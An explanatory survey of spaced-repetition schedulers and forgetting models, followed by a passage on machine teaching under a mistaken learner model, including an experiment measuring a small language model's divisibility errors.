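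FSRS-6 has 21 adjustable parameters. The optimizer fits them to a person's review history by minimizing log loss, according to Expertium's *Benchmark of Spaced Repetition Algorithms*. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a predicted 90 percent chance of recall, the loss is 0.105 if the person remembers the card and 2.303 if they forget it. The FSRS project's *srs benchmark* trains most of its models on older reviews and tests them on newer ones.

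A post on Anki's forum, *FSRS>=5 is a significant regression for a minority of users*, gives results for FSRS-6 on 85.8 million reviews by 2,520 people. With users weighted by the logarithm of their number of reviews, the log loss was 0.346 and the AUC 0.704. Within groups of similar reviews, predicted and actual recall typically differed by about six percentage points. The log loss is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how often people remember their cards. If they remembered 90 percent, always predicting 90 percent would give a log loss of 0.325. An average can also hide the fact that a newer version does worse for some people, as the post's title suggests.

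The choice of measure is also disputed. SuperMemo, which makes a competing scheduler, argues that log loss and AUC are the wrong way to judge the accuracy of predicted probabilities, and prefers its own "Universal Metric". The FSRS project's *fsrs vs sm17* describes a program that scores well on that metric by exploiting how it works, without predicting recall well.

### Reviewing at a recall threshold

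The simplest way to turn a forgetting model into a schedule is to review an item when its recall probability falls to a threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, FSRS sets the interval equal to the stability. For an exponential curve with half-life h and threshold τ, the interval is:

> t = h · log₂(1/τ)

A half-life of four days and a threshold of 90 percent give an interval of 0.61 days.

The best threshold depends on how much time the student has for review. Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, cite simulations of a ten-week course with new material every week and a fixed amount of time for review. The simulated students followed one of two psychological models of memory. Always reviewing the item whose recall probability was closest to 33 percent worked almost as well as the best schedule found by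 exhaustive search. A student with so little time cannot keep the recall probability of every item above 90 percent.

*Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance* reports that adaptive schedules, which combined a memory model with simple economic rules for deciding what to practice, did better than conventional fixed ones. These rules matter because reviews can differ in length. If a forgotten item takes longer to review than a remembered one, waiting until the predicted chance of recall falls to a low threshold makes reviews longer on average.

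### What happens when the half-life is wrong

Suppose the true half-life is four days, but the teacher believes it is eight. With a recall threshold τ of 90 percent, the review comes after 1.22 days instead of 0.61, by which time recall has fallen to 81 percent. In general, if the teacher overestimates the half-life by a factor of k, recall at the time of review is τ^k. With a threefold overestimate, recall is 73 percent. If the teacher believes the half-life is half its true value, recall is 95 percent at each review, but the student reviews twice as often as necessary.

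A single answer reveals little about such an error, because the student still has an 81 percent chance of remembering the item. If each success doubles both the true half-life and the teacher's estimate, the chance of recall at the next review is also 81 percent. Over 100 reviews, the teacher would expect about 90 correct answers but get about 81, which is stronger evidence of the error.

The same error matters more at a lower threshold. If the teacher aims for 33 percent recall and overestimates the half-life twofold, the learner remembers only 11 percent of items at review.

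The shape of the curve can be wrong too. Suppose a card follows the power law above with a stability of ten days, but the teacher uses an exponential curve with the same stability. Both curves fall to 90 percent recall after ten days, so the mistake does no harm at that threshold. At a threshold of 33 percent, the teacher schedules the review after about 105 days, when recall is still 46 percent, instead of after about 183 days.

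### A review rate that rises as recall falls

Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, derive a schedule by weighing forgetting against the effort of reviewing. Their teacher chooses a review rate u, so that the chance of a review in the next short interval dt is u · dt. At each moment, the loss is:

> ½(1 − m)² + ½qu²

The first term penalizes forgetting and the second penalizes frequent reviews. A larger q leads to fewer reviews.

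To find the best rate, let J(m, n, t) be the lowest expected loss from time t until the end of the study period, including a penalty for the student's final state. A review resets m to 1. With probability m the student remembers the item and the forgetting rate falls to (1 − α)n, and otherwise it rises to (1 + β)n. The review therefore reduces the expected future loss by:

> G = J(m, n, t) − m · J(1, (1 − α)n, t) − (1 − m) · J(1, (1 + β)n, t)

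The teacher has to balance this gain against the cost of reviewing, so it minimizes ½qu² − uG. The minimum is at u = G/q, or zero if G is negative. Putting this rate back into the equation for J gives a differential equation, and from its solution Tabibian and colleagues obtain:

> u* = (1 − m)/√q

Their algorithm, MEMORIZE, draws random review times at this rate. With q = 1 and time in days, it schedules reviews at a rate of 0.1 per day when recall is 90 percent and 0.5 per day when recall is 50 percent. The same rule applies under the power-law curve. If there are several independent items, the teacher can run the algorithm separately for each.

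The rule is simple partly because of the penalty on the student's final state, which Tabibian and colleagues say they need for the derivation. Without that penalty, a review just before the end would take effort and gain almost nothing, so the best review rate would fall to zero whatever the recall probability. The result also assumes the forgetting model is correct.

### Evidence from Duolingo's records

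Tabibian and colleagues tested MEMORIZE on two weeks of Duolingo records, covering about 12 million study sessions. Duolingo had recommended review times using its own algorithm, but students often reviewed earlier or later, so the timing of some reviews happened to resemble MEMORIZE's schedule, while the timing of others was closer to a threshold schedule or a constant rate.

For each schedule, the researchers took the quarter of review histories that matched it best, leaving out any that matched more than one. They compared histories with the same number of reviews over similar periods, and judged memory by the last review:

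> empirical forgetting rate = −ln(share recalled) / (time since the previous review)

Review histories resembling MEMORIZE generally had lower forgetting rates. The 322 students with enough data also tended to forget more slowly when they followed MEMORIZE more closely.

Tabibian and colleagues call this a natural experiment, but students chose when to review, and the reasons for their choices may also have affected their memory. The researchers checked that differences in word difficulty did not explain the result, but differences in motivation or in study outside the app still could.

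The measure may also favor some schedules. It does not depend on the interval if forgetting is exponential, but under a power law it falls as the interval grows. Under the power-law curve above, the same memory, with a stability of one day, has a measured rate of 0.105 after one day and 0.077 after nine. Tabibian and colleagues matched histories on the period before the last interval, not on the last interval itself, so a schedule with longer final intervals could look better than it was.

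### How many new cards a student can handle

A schedule for old cards fails if new ones arrive too fast. Reddy, Labutov and colleagues (2016), in *Unbounded Human Learning*, model the Leitner system as a network of queues, one for each deck. A new card joins the first deck. It then moves up a deck each time the student remembers it and down each time the student forgets it. They give the recall probability as:

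> P(recall) = e^(−θd/k)

Here θ is the difficulty, d is the number of days since the last review, and k is the deck number. Reddy and colleagues chose this formula after comparing several on 859,591 reviews from the flashcard program Mnemosyne. The deck number was a better measure of memory strength than the total number of reviews.

Suppose a student can do 100 reviews a day and each card needs ten reviews before it is well learned. The student can sustain ten new cards a day. Twelve would need 120 reviews a day, so the backlog would grow by 20 reviews a day and cards would wait longer. With θ = 0.2, a card in the first deck has a 67 percent chance of recall after two days but only 45 percent after four. With longer waits, more cards fall back or stay in the first deck, so each card needs more than ten reviews and the backlog grows faster.

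Reddy and colleagues predicted that learning would drop sharply once new cards arrived faster than some maximum rate, and they observed this drop in an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers. A scheduler therefore has to limit how quickly it adds new cards, because choosing which old card to show next cannot prevent the overload.

### Choosing between several items

MEMORIZE and threshold rules both treat two items alike if their current recall probabilities are equal, but a student with time for only one review may gain much more from reviewing one item than the other.

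*Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker et al., 2019) uses a greedy method for this problem. At each step, the teacher picks the concept whose review would most increase expected recall over the remaining time. Suppose a student has a 50 percent chance of remembering each of two words. The first has a half-life of one day and the second has a half-life of four days, and a review would double either half-life. With eight days left, reviewing the first word adds about 2.0 to its recall probability summed over those days, and reviewing the second adds about 3.6, so the teacher picks the second. With only one day left, the gains are almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

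The greedy teacher does not plan later reviews. A reinforcement learning scheduler can account for them by learning a rule through trial and error, with recall at the end of the course as its reward. Training takes far more courses than real students could provide, so a simulated learner built from a forgetting model is a natural substitute. If that model overstates how much a review helps, the scheduler will learn to rely on reviews that help real students less than the model predicts.

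### A trial in Spanish classes

Lindsey and colleagues tested personalized review with 179 eighth-grade students taking Spanish at a school near Denver. The course covered ten chapters, roughly one a week. For each chapter, the students had three 20- to 30-minute sessions with a flashcard program that asked for Spanish translations and then showed the right answers.

For each student, the researchers randomly divided each chapter's vocabulary among three review methods. The "massed" method kept reviewing the current chapter, the "generic" method reviewed the previous one, and the personalized method could choose from any chapter so far. Each student used all three methods, so differences between students could not favor any one method.

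The personalized method used a model called DASH, for difficulty, ability and study history:

> P(recall) = logistic[a − d + Σ (φ_w · log(1 + c_w) − ψ_w · log(1 + n_w))]

The logistic function turns the score in brackets into a probability. Here a is the student's ability and d is the item's difficulty. For each time window w, n_w is the number of times the student tried the item and c_w is the number of correct answers. The windows cover the last hour, day, week and month, and the whole course, so the model can weight recent practice differently from older practice. Because it estimates abilities and difficulties from all students' answers, it can make a prediction even when a student has seldom seen an item.

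The program prioritized items with predicted recall close to 33 percent. All three methods gave the same amount of review, but at very different intervals.

| Review method | Reviews per item | Average days between reviews | Forgetting over a 28-day break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed | 8.03 | 0.12 | 18.1% |
| Generic | 8.05 | 1.69 | 17.1% |
| Personalized | 8.03 | 4.70 | 15.7% |

On an exam at the end of the semester, students remembered 12.4 percent more of the personalized items than of the massed items, and 8.3 percent more than of the generic items. On a second exam 28 days later, which tested the other half of the vocabulary, the advantages were 16.5 and 10.0 percent. The benefit was largest for early chapters. (The paper prints t-values of 1.01 and 1.11 for the comparisons with massed review. These are too small for the reported p-values, and are probably misprints for 10.1 and 11.1.)

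This is strong evidence for the personalized method as a whole, especially since students also met the same words in class and in homework. It is weaker evidence for personalization itself because, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, the method also spread reviews over a longer period and returned to older chapters. They argue that reviewing old material indiscriminately would probably not have worked as well, but the trial did not include a fixed schedule that returned to all earlier chapters.

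### A trial in a driving-theory app

*Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of MEMORIZE in a German app for the written driving test. About 50,700 adults took part between December 2019 and July 2020. They decided when and how long to study, and the app chose the questions.

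The SELECT algorithm chooses a question with probability proportional to 1 − m. In practice, the app put questions the learner had never seen first, from easiest to hardest. It then sorted the rest by this probability, starting with those the learner was most likely to have forgotten.

| Group | Method | Learners assigned | Learners analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | New questions first, then lowest predicted recall | 10,151 | 1,564 |
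| Difficulty | Repeated cycles from easy to hard | 34,029 | 7,582 |
| Random | Random questions | 13,600 | 2,335 |

(The groups add up to more than 50,700, presumably because some people reinstalled the app and joined a second group.)

Upadhyay and colleagues compared questions that learners had reviewed equally often over similar periods. The typical forgetting rate in the select group was about 48 percent lower than in the random group and 40 percent lower than in the difficulty group. By their summary, the select group remembered the content about 69 percent longer. The select group had the lower median rate in 83.5 percent of the comparisons, and the difference was significant in two-thirds of them.

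However, the comparison is not fully randomized. The researchers excluded 6,774 people who had switched groups by reinstalling the app and 32,445 who had used it for less than two days, reasoning that no algorithm could help someone who was cramming. But the algorithm affected who stayed, since people in the SELECT group were more likely to quit within the first two days. About 15 percent of that group remained in the analysis, compared with 22 percent of the difficulty group and 17 percent of the random group. If people who found the questions hard were especially likely to leave the SELECT group, those who stayed would have better memories on average, even if SELECT taught them nothing extra.

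The trial also did not compare SELECT with another schedule based on a forgetting model, such as a recall threshold, so it is evidence for showing people what they are likely to have forgotten, but not for SELECT's exact formula. The researchers measured memory by answers in the app, whereas Lindsey and colleagues gave every student the same kind of final exam.

### Why better predictions may not give better schedules

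A forgetting model can predict recall accurately under an existing schedule and still be wrong about another. In Tabibian and colleagues' model, a successful review lowers the forgetting rate by the same proportion however soon it comes. With α = 0.5, ten successful reviews in a row would make the half-life 1,024 times longer, even if they all took place within a minute. Laboratory studies have found instead that reviewing something still in short-term memory does little for long-term recall. Letting the effect of a review vary with time did not improve the researchers' predictions on Duolingo's records, but a teacher who trusted the simpler model about rapid repetition would schedule useless reviews.

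Predictions can also become more accurate without changing the order of the cards. If a program always starts with the card least likely to be recalled, lowering every prediction by five percentage points would not change what a student with 20 minutes reviews. If the program instead schedules each review for when predicted recall falls to a threshold, the same change would bring every review forward. In the Duolingo results, half-life regression had a much smaller average error than Leitner but was slightly worse at ranking, as measured by AUC.

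Settles and Meeder compared the two methods in a six-week randomized experiment with nearly a million Duolingo students. They measured how many students came back the next day, not how much they learned. Half-life regression had no significant effect on overall activity or new lessons, but the rate of return to practice sessions fell by 7.3 percent. Settles and Meeder still considered the method an improvement, because students had previously practiced just to keep their progress meters full and now said the meters were more accurate.

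Students later complained that some words seemed to fade quickly however much they practiced. The cause was large negative weights on some of the word features. For example, a form of the German word "war" ("was") had a weight of −1.10, which cut its predicted half-life by more than half. Settles and Meeder then tested the model without these features in a two-week experiment with 3.3 million students. The two versions had the same average error on past data, but the simpler one increased next-day return by 12 percent overall and by 9.5 percent for practice.

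## What happens when the learner model is wrong

With flashcards, overestimating the half-life by a factor of two lowered recall at each review only from 90 to 81 percent. In other kinds of lessons, a similar error can leave the learner with half the target value, or with the wrong answer most of the time.

Optimizing a lesson makes it fragile, because a smallest teaching set has no spare examples. If a version-space learner needs ten examples and a real student takes in each one with a probability of 95 percent, the student will take in all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The teacher also places each example where the assumed learning rule responds to it most. A learner with a different rule may respond much less, as people did to the lines near the boundary in Patil and colleagues' trial.

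### A wrong penalty

The one-example lesson for ridge regression shows how the damage depends on the lesson. The teacher raises the label to offset the penalty it thinks the learner applies. Substituting that label into the learner's estimate gives:

> slope learned = θ* · (x² + assumed λ) / (x² + true λ)

Suppose the target slope is 2 and the teacher assumes that λ is 1. The teacher can show either the label 4 at x = 1 or the label 20.2 at x = 10.

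| True λ | Slope learned from (1, 4) | Slope learned from (10, 20.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.96 |

Both lessons teach the slope exactly if the model is right. If it is wrong, the lesson at x = 1 can produce double or half the intended slope, while the lesson at x = 10 is off by at most 2 percent because x² is much larger than any of these penalties. A teacher that trusts its model has no reason to prefer the safer lesson at x = 10, and it will choose x = 1 if large values of x are harder to show.

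A learner can correct the teacher's mistake if it knows both its own learning rule and the teacher's model of it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the target slope is 1, and the teacher shows the label 2 at x = 1 because it assumes that λ is 1. The learner's λ is actually 2, so it would learn a slope of 2/3 from that label. But a learner that knows the teacher's assumption can work out that the teacher meant a slope of 1, replace the label with 3, and learn the right slope.

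Sometimes an error in the learner model matters in only one direction. The earlier lesson for a support vector machine used four copies of the positive example x = 1/2 to teach a parameter of 2, assuming that λ was 1. If λ is actually 2, the learner reaches only 1. If λ is 1/2, the learner still reaches 2 and goes no further, because the examples' hinge loss is zero from that point on.

### A wrong guess about what the learner already believes

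Devidze and colleagues studied these errors for the score-keeping learner. Their teacher computes the shortest lesson that, according to its model of the learner, reduces the expected error to ε. They evaluate the real learner's final error and the lesson's length compared with a fully informed teacher's lesson.

Suppose the teacher is wrong only about the learner's starting scores. For every hypothesis, its estimate is at least (1 − δ₁) times the true score and at most (1 + δ₂) times it. Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's error is then at most:

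> ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If every estimate is within 50 percent of the true score, this factor is 1.5/0.5, or 3. A teacher aiming for an error of 0.1 percent is then guaranteed an error of at most 0.3 percent. The lesson is also no longer than the best lesson for an error one-third of the target.

The guarantee fails if the teacher leaves out a hypothesis that the learner considers plausible. The teacher's estimate for that hypothesis is zero, which makes δ₁ equal to 1 and the bound infinite. The teacher may never show an example that contradicts the missing hypothesis.

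### A wrong learning rate

An error in the learning rate η can do far more damage than an error in a starting score. The learner uses a starting score only once, however long the lesson is, but it multiplies by (1 − η) with every contradicting example, so an error in η compounds.

Suppose the teacher wants to cut a wrong hypothesis's score to 0.001 of its starting value, and every example contradicts that hypothesis. If the learner's true η is 0.5, the lesson needs ten examples.

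| η the teacher assumes | Examples given | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 66 | practically none |

Suppose a learner multiplies a wrong hypothesis's score by 1 − η each time an example contradicts it, and the teacher wants to reduce that score from 1 to 0.001. If η is actually 0.5, this takes 10 examples. A teacher that assumes η is 0.9 stops after three, when the score is still 0.125, or 125 times the target. A teacher that assumes η is 0.1 reaches the target but gives 66 examples, 56 more than the learner needs.

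The effect is worse with many hypotheses. The earlier learner with 1,000 candidate thresholds and an η of 1/2 needed 34 examples to pick the right one 99 percent of the time. A teacher that assumes an η of 0.9 would stop after ten examples. The 999 wrong candidates would each still have 1/32 of their starting score, so the learner would pick the right threshold only 3 percent of the time.

Devidze and colleagues prove that no general guarantee is possible. However small the error in η, there is some task on which a teacher that overestimates η leaves the learner wrong at least half the time. Their proof needs only two hypotheses, the target and one that mislabels everything. For example, η is again 0.5, the teacher assumes it is 0.9, and the goal is 0.1 percent error. The learner starts out thinking the wrong hypothesis is 100 times as likely as the target. The teacher calculates that five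 examples will reduce those odds to 0.001, but they reduce them only to about 3.1, so the learner picks the wrong hypothesis 76 percent of the time.

Underestimating η makes the lesson too long, and there is no general limit on the excess. For any error level, however small, Devidze and colleagues construct a task on which a teacher who underestimates η and has a much easier goal gives as many examples as an informed teacher would need to reach that level.

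### Stopping at the wrong time

A wrong learning rate could lead the teacher to pick the wrong examples or to stop at the wrong time. In experiments by Devidze and colleagues, stopping at the wrong time seemed to cause most of the failures.

The formula for the greedy teacher suggests why. The value of the first example is η times the sum of the scores of the hypotheses it contradicts, each weighted by its error rate. A wrong η changes the value of every first example by the same proportion, so the teacher still picks the right one. Later choices can change, because a teacher that assumes a high η treats a hypothesis as nearly ruled out after one contradiction and moves on to others. Even a poorly chosen example usually helps the learner, so choosing examples poorly tends to do less harm than leaving them out.

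An earlier simulation by Singla and colleagues fits this explanation. Their STRICT teacher uses a parameter α in place of η, and a larger α means that learners respond more strongly to contradictions. They simulated learners with α values of 1, 2 and 3, and a teacher that assumed any value from 1 to 5 did as well as one that knew the true value. The assumed value makes a large difference for a hypothesis that was fully confident in a wrong label, which keeps 27 percent of its score when α is 1 and 0.7 percent when α is 5. It makes much less difference for a hypothesis with a confidence of only 0.1, which keeps 48 percent when α is 1 and 38 percent when α is 5.

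Stopping early seems to have mattered less in that simulation. The set-cover teacher, which assumes that one contradiction is enough, kept giving examples after its model wrongly indicated that the learner was finished. It chose these extra examples at random, which wasted much of the lesson.

A teacher can avoid most stopping errors by testing the learner and continuing to teach until the learner performs well enough. Devidze and colleagues recommend this, although the teacher must be able to interact with the learner.

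### Steps that overshoot

If a teacher assumes the wrong learning rate for a gradient learner, its examples can move the learner away from the target. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) analyzes learners that fit a linear model by squared error, with accurate labels. When the input x points from the learner's current weights toward the target, each example multiplies the gap between them by 1 − η‖x‖², where η is the learner's true learning rate. The gap therefore grows if η‖x‖² is greater than 2.

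If the teacher can choose any length for x, the best choice makes η‖x‖² equal to 1, so the learner reaches the target in one step. A teacher that assumes an η of 0.1 therefore uses an x with a squared length of 10. If η is really 0.15, the learner overshoots by half the original distance, and the next example brings it closer. If η is 0.2, the learner jumps back and forth between two points equally far from the target. If η is 0.25, each example multiplies the learner's distance from the target by 1.5.

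Yeo and colleagues require that η‖x‖² be at most 2. A teacher that observes the learner's parameters perfectly after every step can still break this rule if it misjudges how far the next step will go. It then has to revise its estimate of η or use shorter steps.

Mistakes about the learner's current parameters do less harm in this model. Yeo and colleagues prove that the distance to the target still shrinks at a steady rate if the teacher's view of the parameters is slightly noisy. In their simulations, more noise made the lessons longer, but the learners still reached the target.

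### Missing labels and different features

Devidze and colleagues also considered a teacher that understands the learner's updating but not the task. It may have correct labels for only some of the images it could show. If those images are a random sample, the teacher can estimate each hypothesis's error rate, and the learner's final error is at most:

> (ε · Q_max + δ) / Q₀(target)

Q_max is the largest starting score, Q₀(target) is the target's starting score, and δ is the largest amount by which the teacher misjudges any error rate. This bound can be very weak. With 67 hypotheses and equal starting scores, it is ε + 67δ, so a misjudgment of one percentage point allows an error of more than 67 percent.

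The sample can also make the lesson much longer. In one of Devidze and colleagues' illustrations, two images near the boundary are enough to teach a version-space learner. If the sample leaves out those two, the teacher needs six others, and in some constructed cases it needs arbitrarily many. To exclude such cases, Devidze and colleagues assume that the sample contains a close substitute for any image the teacher might want, and that each hypothesis gives nearly all substitutes the same label as the originals, a condition they call smoothness. Their guarantee also requires η to be below 1, since a version-space learner might need one particular image to rule out a hypothesis.

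The teacher and learner may also use different features to describe the images, as Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected with their Chinese characters. A hypothesis may then label an image differently under the two sets of features, so the teacher counts an example as contradicting a hypothesis when, for the learner, it doesn't. Under the smoothness condition, this can happen for at most k examples. The bound on the error then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η)^k. With η = 0.5 and k = 3, the bound is eight times as large.

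### A simulation with moths and butterflies

Devidze and colleagues tested all four kinds of error on a task of telling moths from butterflies. They used 160 images and 67 hypotheses derived from crowd workers' earlier answers. The simulated learner began with equal scores for all the hypotheses and had an η of 0.5, and the teacher aimed for an error of 0.1 percent. For comparison, they gave random lessons 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as long as the best lesson. They averaged the results over ten runs.

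Each experiment introduced one type of error. In some, the teacher's estimates of the starting scores were off by up to 80 percent. In others, its estimate of η was too high or too low by up to 0.4. The remaining experiments gave the teacher labels for as few as half the images, or features shifted in random directions.

The results matched the theorems. The lessons were robust to errors in the starting scores, missing labels and shifted features. When the teacher overestimated η, the learner's final error could be high, and when it underestimated η, the lesson could become very long. The extremes were 0.9 and 0.1, as in the table above.

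With missing labels and shifted features, errors were much smaller than the bounds allow, probably because the images were spread fairly evenly and no lesson depended on a few unusual ones. The learner also followed the score-keeping rule exactly, with only one detail wrong at a time. A person may follow a different rule, and the simulation can't show how much that would matter. Such a mismatch mattered a great deal for Brückner and Nioche's planners when the simulated student had no memory.

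### Learners that misapply their own hypotheses

All these learners can tell whether an example fits a hypothesis. But a student testing the hypothesis "prime numbers" may wrongly think that 27 is prime. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives each pair of concept c and example x an error rate γ(c, x), the probability that the learner misjudges whether c includes x.

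Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher shows 27 as a positive example to rule out "primes". If the learner mistakes 27 for a prime 10 percent of the time, the example fails that often. The teacher could instead show 13 as a negative example, which also rules out "primes" and which the learner might misjudge only 1 percent of the time.

A learner that discards a concept after one apparent contradiction can lose the target permanently through a single slip. Telle and colleagues compare this naive learner with a prudent one, which counts how many examples seem to fit each concept and picks the concept with the highest count. They then ask for a lesson that probably leads to an approximately correct concept:

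> P[sim(c, c*) ≥ q] ≥ p

Here c is the concept the learner picks, c* is the target, and sim is the share of items on which the two agree. The teacher chooses q, how close c should be to c*, and p, how likely it should be that c is that close.

If the learner also has to apply the concept, the measure of similarity includes its mistakes in doing so, so the target may not be the best concept to teach. For example, a learner that misapplies the target to 20 percent of items is right 80 percent of the time. It would do better with a simpler rule that agrees with the target on 95 percent of items, if it could apply that rule without error.

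Telle and colleagues illustrate the benefit of knowing the error rates with two concepts that disagree on two examples. The learner misjudges x₁ 10 percent of the time and x₂ 20 percent of the time, whichever concept it is checking. The prudent learner gives the target the higher count with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when shown only x₂, 0.81 when shown only x₁, and 0.8928 when shown both. For the naive learner, adding x₂ to x₁ lowers the probability that only the target survives from 0.81 to 0.71, because the second example gives the learner another chance to discard the target.

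Extra examples can hurt the prudent learner even when its error rates are below one-half and don't depend on the concept, contrary to a theorem that Telle and colleagues state. The learner counts every example equally, so an unreliable judgment can cancel a reliable one. If it misjudged x₂ 40 percent of the time, for example, adding x₂ to x₁ would lower the probability of success from 0.81 to about 0.75.

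Finding the best lesson is slow even when the teacher knows every error rate. Telle and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every set of up to k examples, and they show that k probably has to stay in the exponent of the running time. With 1,000 possible examples, there are about 166 million sets of three.

### The divisibility experiment

Telle and colleagues tested whether such errors affect teaching, using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model from August 2025, with its reasoning effort set to minimal. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the examples were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. They first measured the model's error rates by asking it 20 times, for each number and concept, whether the number was a multiple, for a total of 100,000 questions.

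The lessons used numbers that are multiples of exactly one of the five divisors. For each number, the model was asked 100 times which of the five divided it. On numbers with a low average error rate, the model was wrong less than 10 percent of the time, and often never. A teacher that ignored the error rates could easily have picked a number on which the model was wrong more than half the time, or even every time.

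A high error rate didn't always lead to a wrong answer. The model might be unsure whether 7 divides 745, but it can see that 5 does and has no need to check the rest. (Telle and colleagues use 735 to make this point, but 735 is a multiple of both 5 and 7.)

The experiment is a narrow test of teaching. The model chose from five concepts listed in the question, and answering required the same divisibility checks that Telle and colleagues had measured, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. The correlation was weaker when they made the task harder by showing one positive and one negative example. They also tried two simple methods that used the error rates to choose examples. With the resulting pairs, the model answered wrongly between 39 and 100 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for random guessing among the five concepts.

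With single examples, the same methods produced at most 2 percent wrong answers, but that low error can be misleading. One method chose 305 to teach multiples of 11 and 132 to teach multiples of 13, though neither number is a multiple of its target. The low error in those cases only means that the model correctly named 5 for 305 and 11 for 132.

Telle and colleagues used a small model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes on this task. Their results therefore don't show how much deductive errors matter for stronger models on harder concepts. Error rates would also be hard to measure for human students, because a teacher can't ask a student 100,000 questions before the lesson.

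### Lessons that tolerate error

A teacher can make a lesson more tolerant of errors in the learner model by giving up some efficiency, most simply by including spare examples. Suppose the student who takes in each example 95 percent of the time sees all ten twice, which doubles the length of the lesson. If the misses are independent, the chance of taking in each example at least once rises to 99.75 percent, and the chance of taking in all ten rises from 60 to 98 percent.

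For a score-keeping learner, the teacher can plan for the slowest learning rate it considers plausible. If η could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a lesson of 20 examples cuts the wrong hypothesis's score to 0.001 or less in every case. A learner with an η of 0.9 needs only three examples, so this plan can include up to 17 more than the learner needs.

For a gradient learner, the teacher can use smaller steps. Yeo and colleagues consider a learning rate that varies randomly from round to round, with mean η and standard deviation σ. To keep the learner from moving away from the target on average, the squared length of x must be at most:

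> 2η / (σ² + η²)

If the mean and standard deviation of the learning rate are both 0.1, this limit is 10. An example with a squared length of 10 would reach the target in one step if the learning rate were always 0.1, but here it leaves the expected squared distance unchanged. With a squared length of 5, each example halves the expected squared distance.

Zhu and colleagues propose two objectives for teaching a class that shares one lesson. The teacher can minimize the risk for the learner who does worst, or the average risk across learners. Both objectives also apply to a single student whose penalty λ is unknown. Suppose λ is either 0 or 3, the target slope is 2, and the teacher can show one example at x = 1. The label that minimizes the worst error is 3.2, which leads to a slope of 3.2 if λ is 0 and 0.8 if λ is 3. If both penalties are equally likely and the risk is the squared error,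 the best label is about 2.35, which leads to slopes of 2.35 and 0.59. Either label could leave the student's slope more than 1 away from the target. If the teacher can use x = 10 instead, a label of about 20.3 leads to 2.03 or 1.97, so here a better choice of x helps far more than a better label.

A teacher can also adapt to what the learner currently believes. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) models a learner that prefers small changes to its current hypothesis, so the effect of an example depends on that hypothesis. In the paper's simulations of learners that departed from the assumed preferences, a teacher that observed the learner's current hypothesis and adapted to it did better than the set-cover teacher, even at a noise level of 0.9.

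## Teaching a learner whose way of learning is unknown

A teacher can lengthen a lesson to allow for some error in its learner model, but sometimes it has no model. A tutor may not know which features of a picture a student looks at or which rules the student is considering. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* that a teacher who has no model and cannot question the learner does no better, in the worst case, than one who shows random examples.

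Their first proof uses items like these six, each with three features:

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | positive |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | positive |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | positive |
| −A | −1 | −2 | −3 | negative |
| −B | −2 | −1 | −3 | negative |
| −C | −2 | −3 | −1 | negative |

The learner looks at only one feature and places a threshold on it. If it uses feature 2, B and −B are the items nearest the boundary, and those two examples teach it all six labels. If a teacher who doesn't know the feature leaves out B, a learner that uses feature 2 sees no positive item with a value below 2 on that feature, so it may put the threshold at 1.5 and get B wrong. Every item is essential in this way for some feature, so the teacher has to show all six. With 100 features, the teacher would have to show all 200 items, although two would be enough if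 it knew the feature.

In the second proof, the teacher knows the learner's features but not its doubts. Suppose a basket holds 100 safe mushrooms. The learner is sure about 90 of them but thinks one of the other ten might be poisonous. A teacher who knows which ten can show just those, while a teacher who doesn't has to show all 100.

In a large domain where some error is acceptable, the teacher needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the acceptable error. Random examples do about as well. Both proofs rely on classes built so that any item could be the crucial one. A real teacher can usually rule out most such learners, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the teacher would do with a reasonable guess about how the learner learns.

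### Finding the learner's mistakes

Teaching works much better if the teacher can quiz the learner. In each round of Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm, the learner adopts a rule that fits every example so far, and the teacher tests that rule on all m items.

1. Give each item a weight of 1/m, and draw a random cutoff for it from an exponential distribution.
2. Find the items the learner gets wrong. If there are none, stop.
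3. If the weights of those items add up to less than 1, double them all. Whenever an item's weight passes its cutoff, show that item with its correct label. Keep doubling until the total reaches 1.
4. Let the learner update its rule, and return to step 2.

Suppose the items are the numbers 1 to 8, and the target labels 1 to 5 white and 6 to 8 black. The learner considers only threshold rules, but the teacher doesn't know this. The cutoffs for the eight numbers happen to be 0.40, 0.15, 0.30, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.30.

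| Learner's rule | Mistakes | Their weight after doubling | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is black | 1 to 5 | 1/4 each | 2 and 4, white |
| Black from 5 | 5 | 1 | 5, white |
| Everything is white | 6, 7 and 8 | 1/2 each | 6 and 8, black |
| Black from 6 | none | | none |

The teacher used five examples, while a teacher who knew about the thresholds would have needed only examples 5 and 6. Each set of mistakes contained 5 or 6, which is why the method works. Any teaching set must include at least one mistake of every wrong rule, so each doubling step doubles the weight of at least one item in the smallest teaching set. No weight exceeds 2, so an item's weight can double at most log₂(2m) times. If the smallest set has t items, there can be at most t · log₂(2m) doubling steps.

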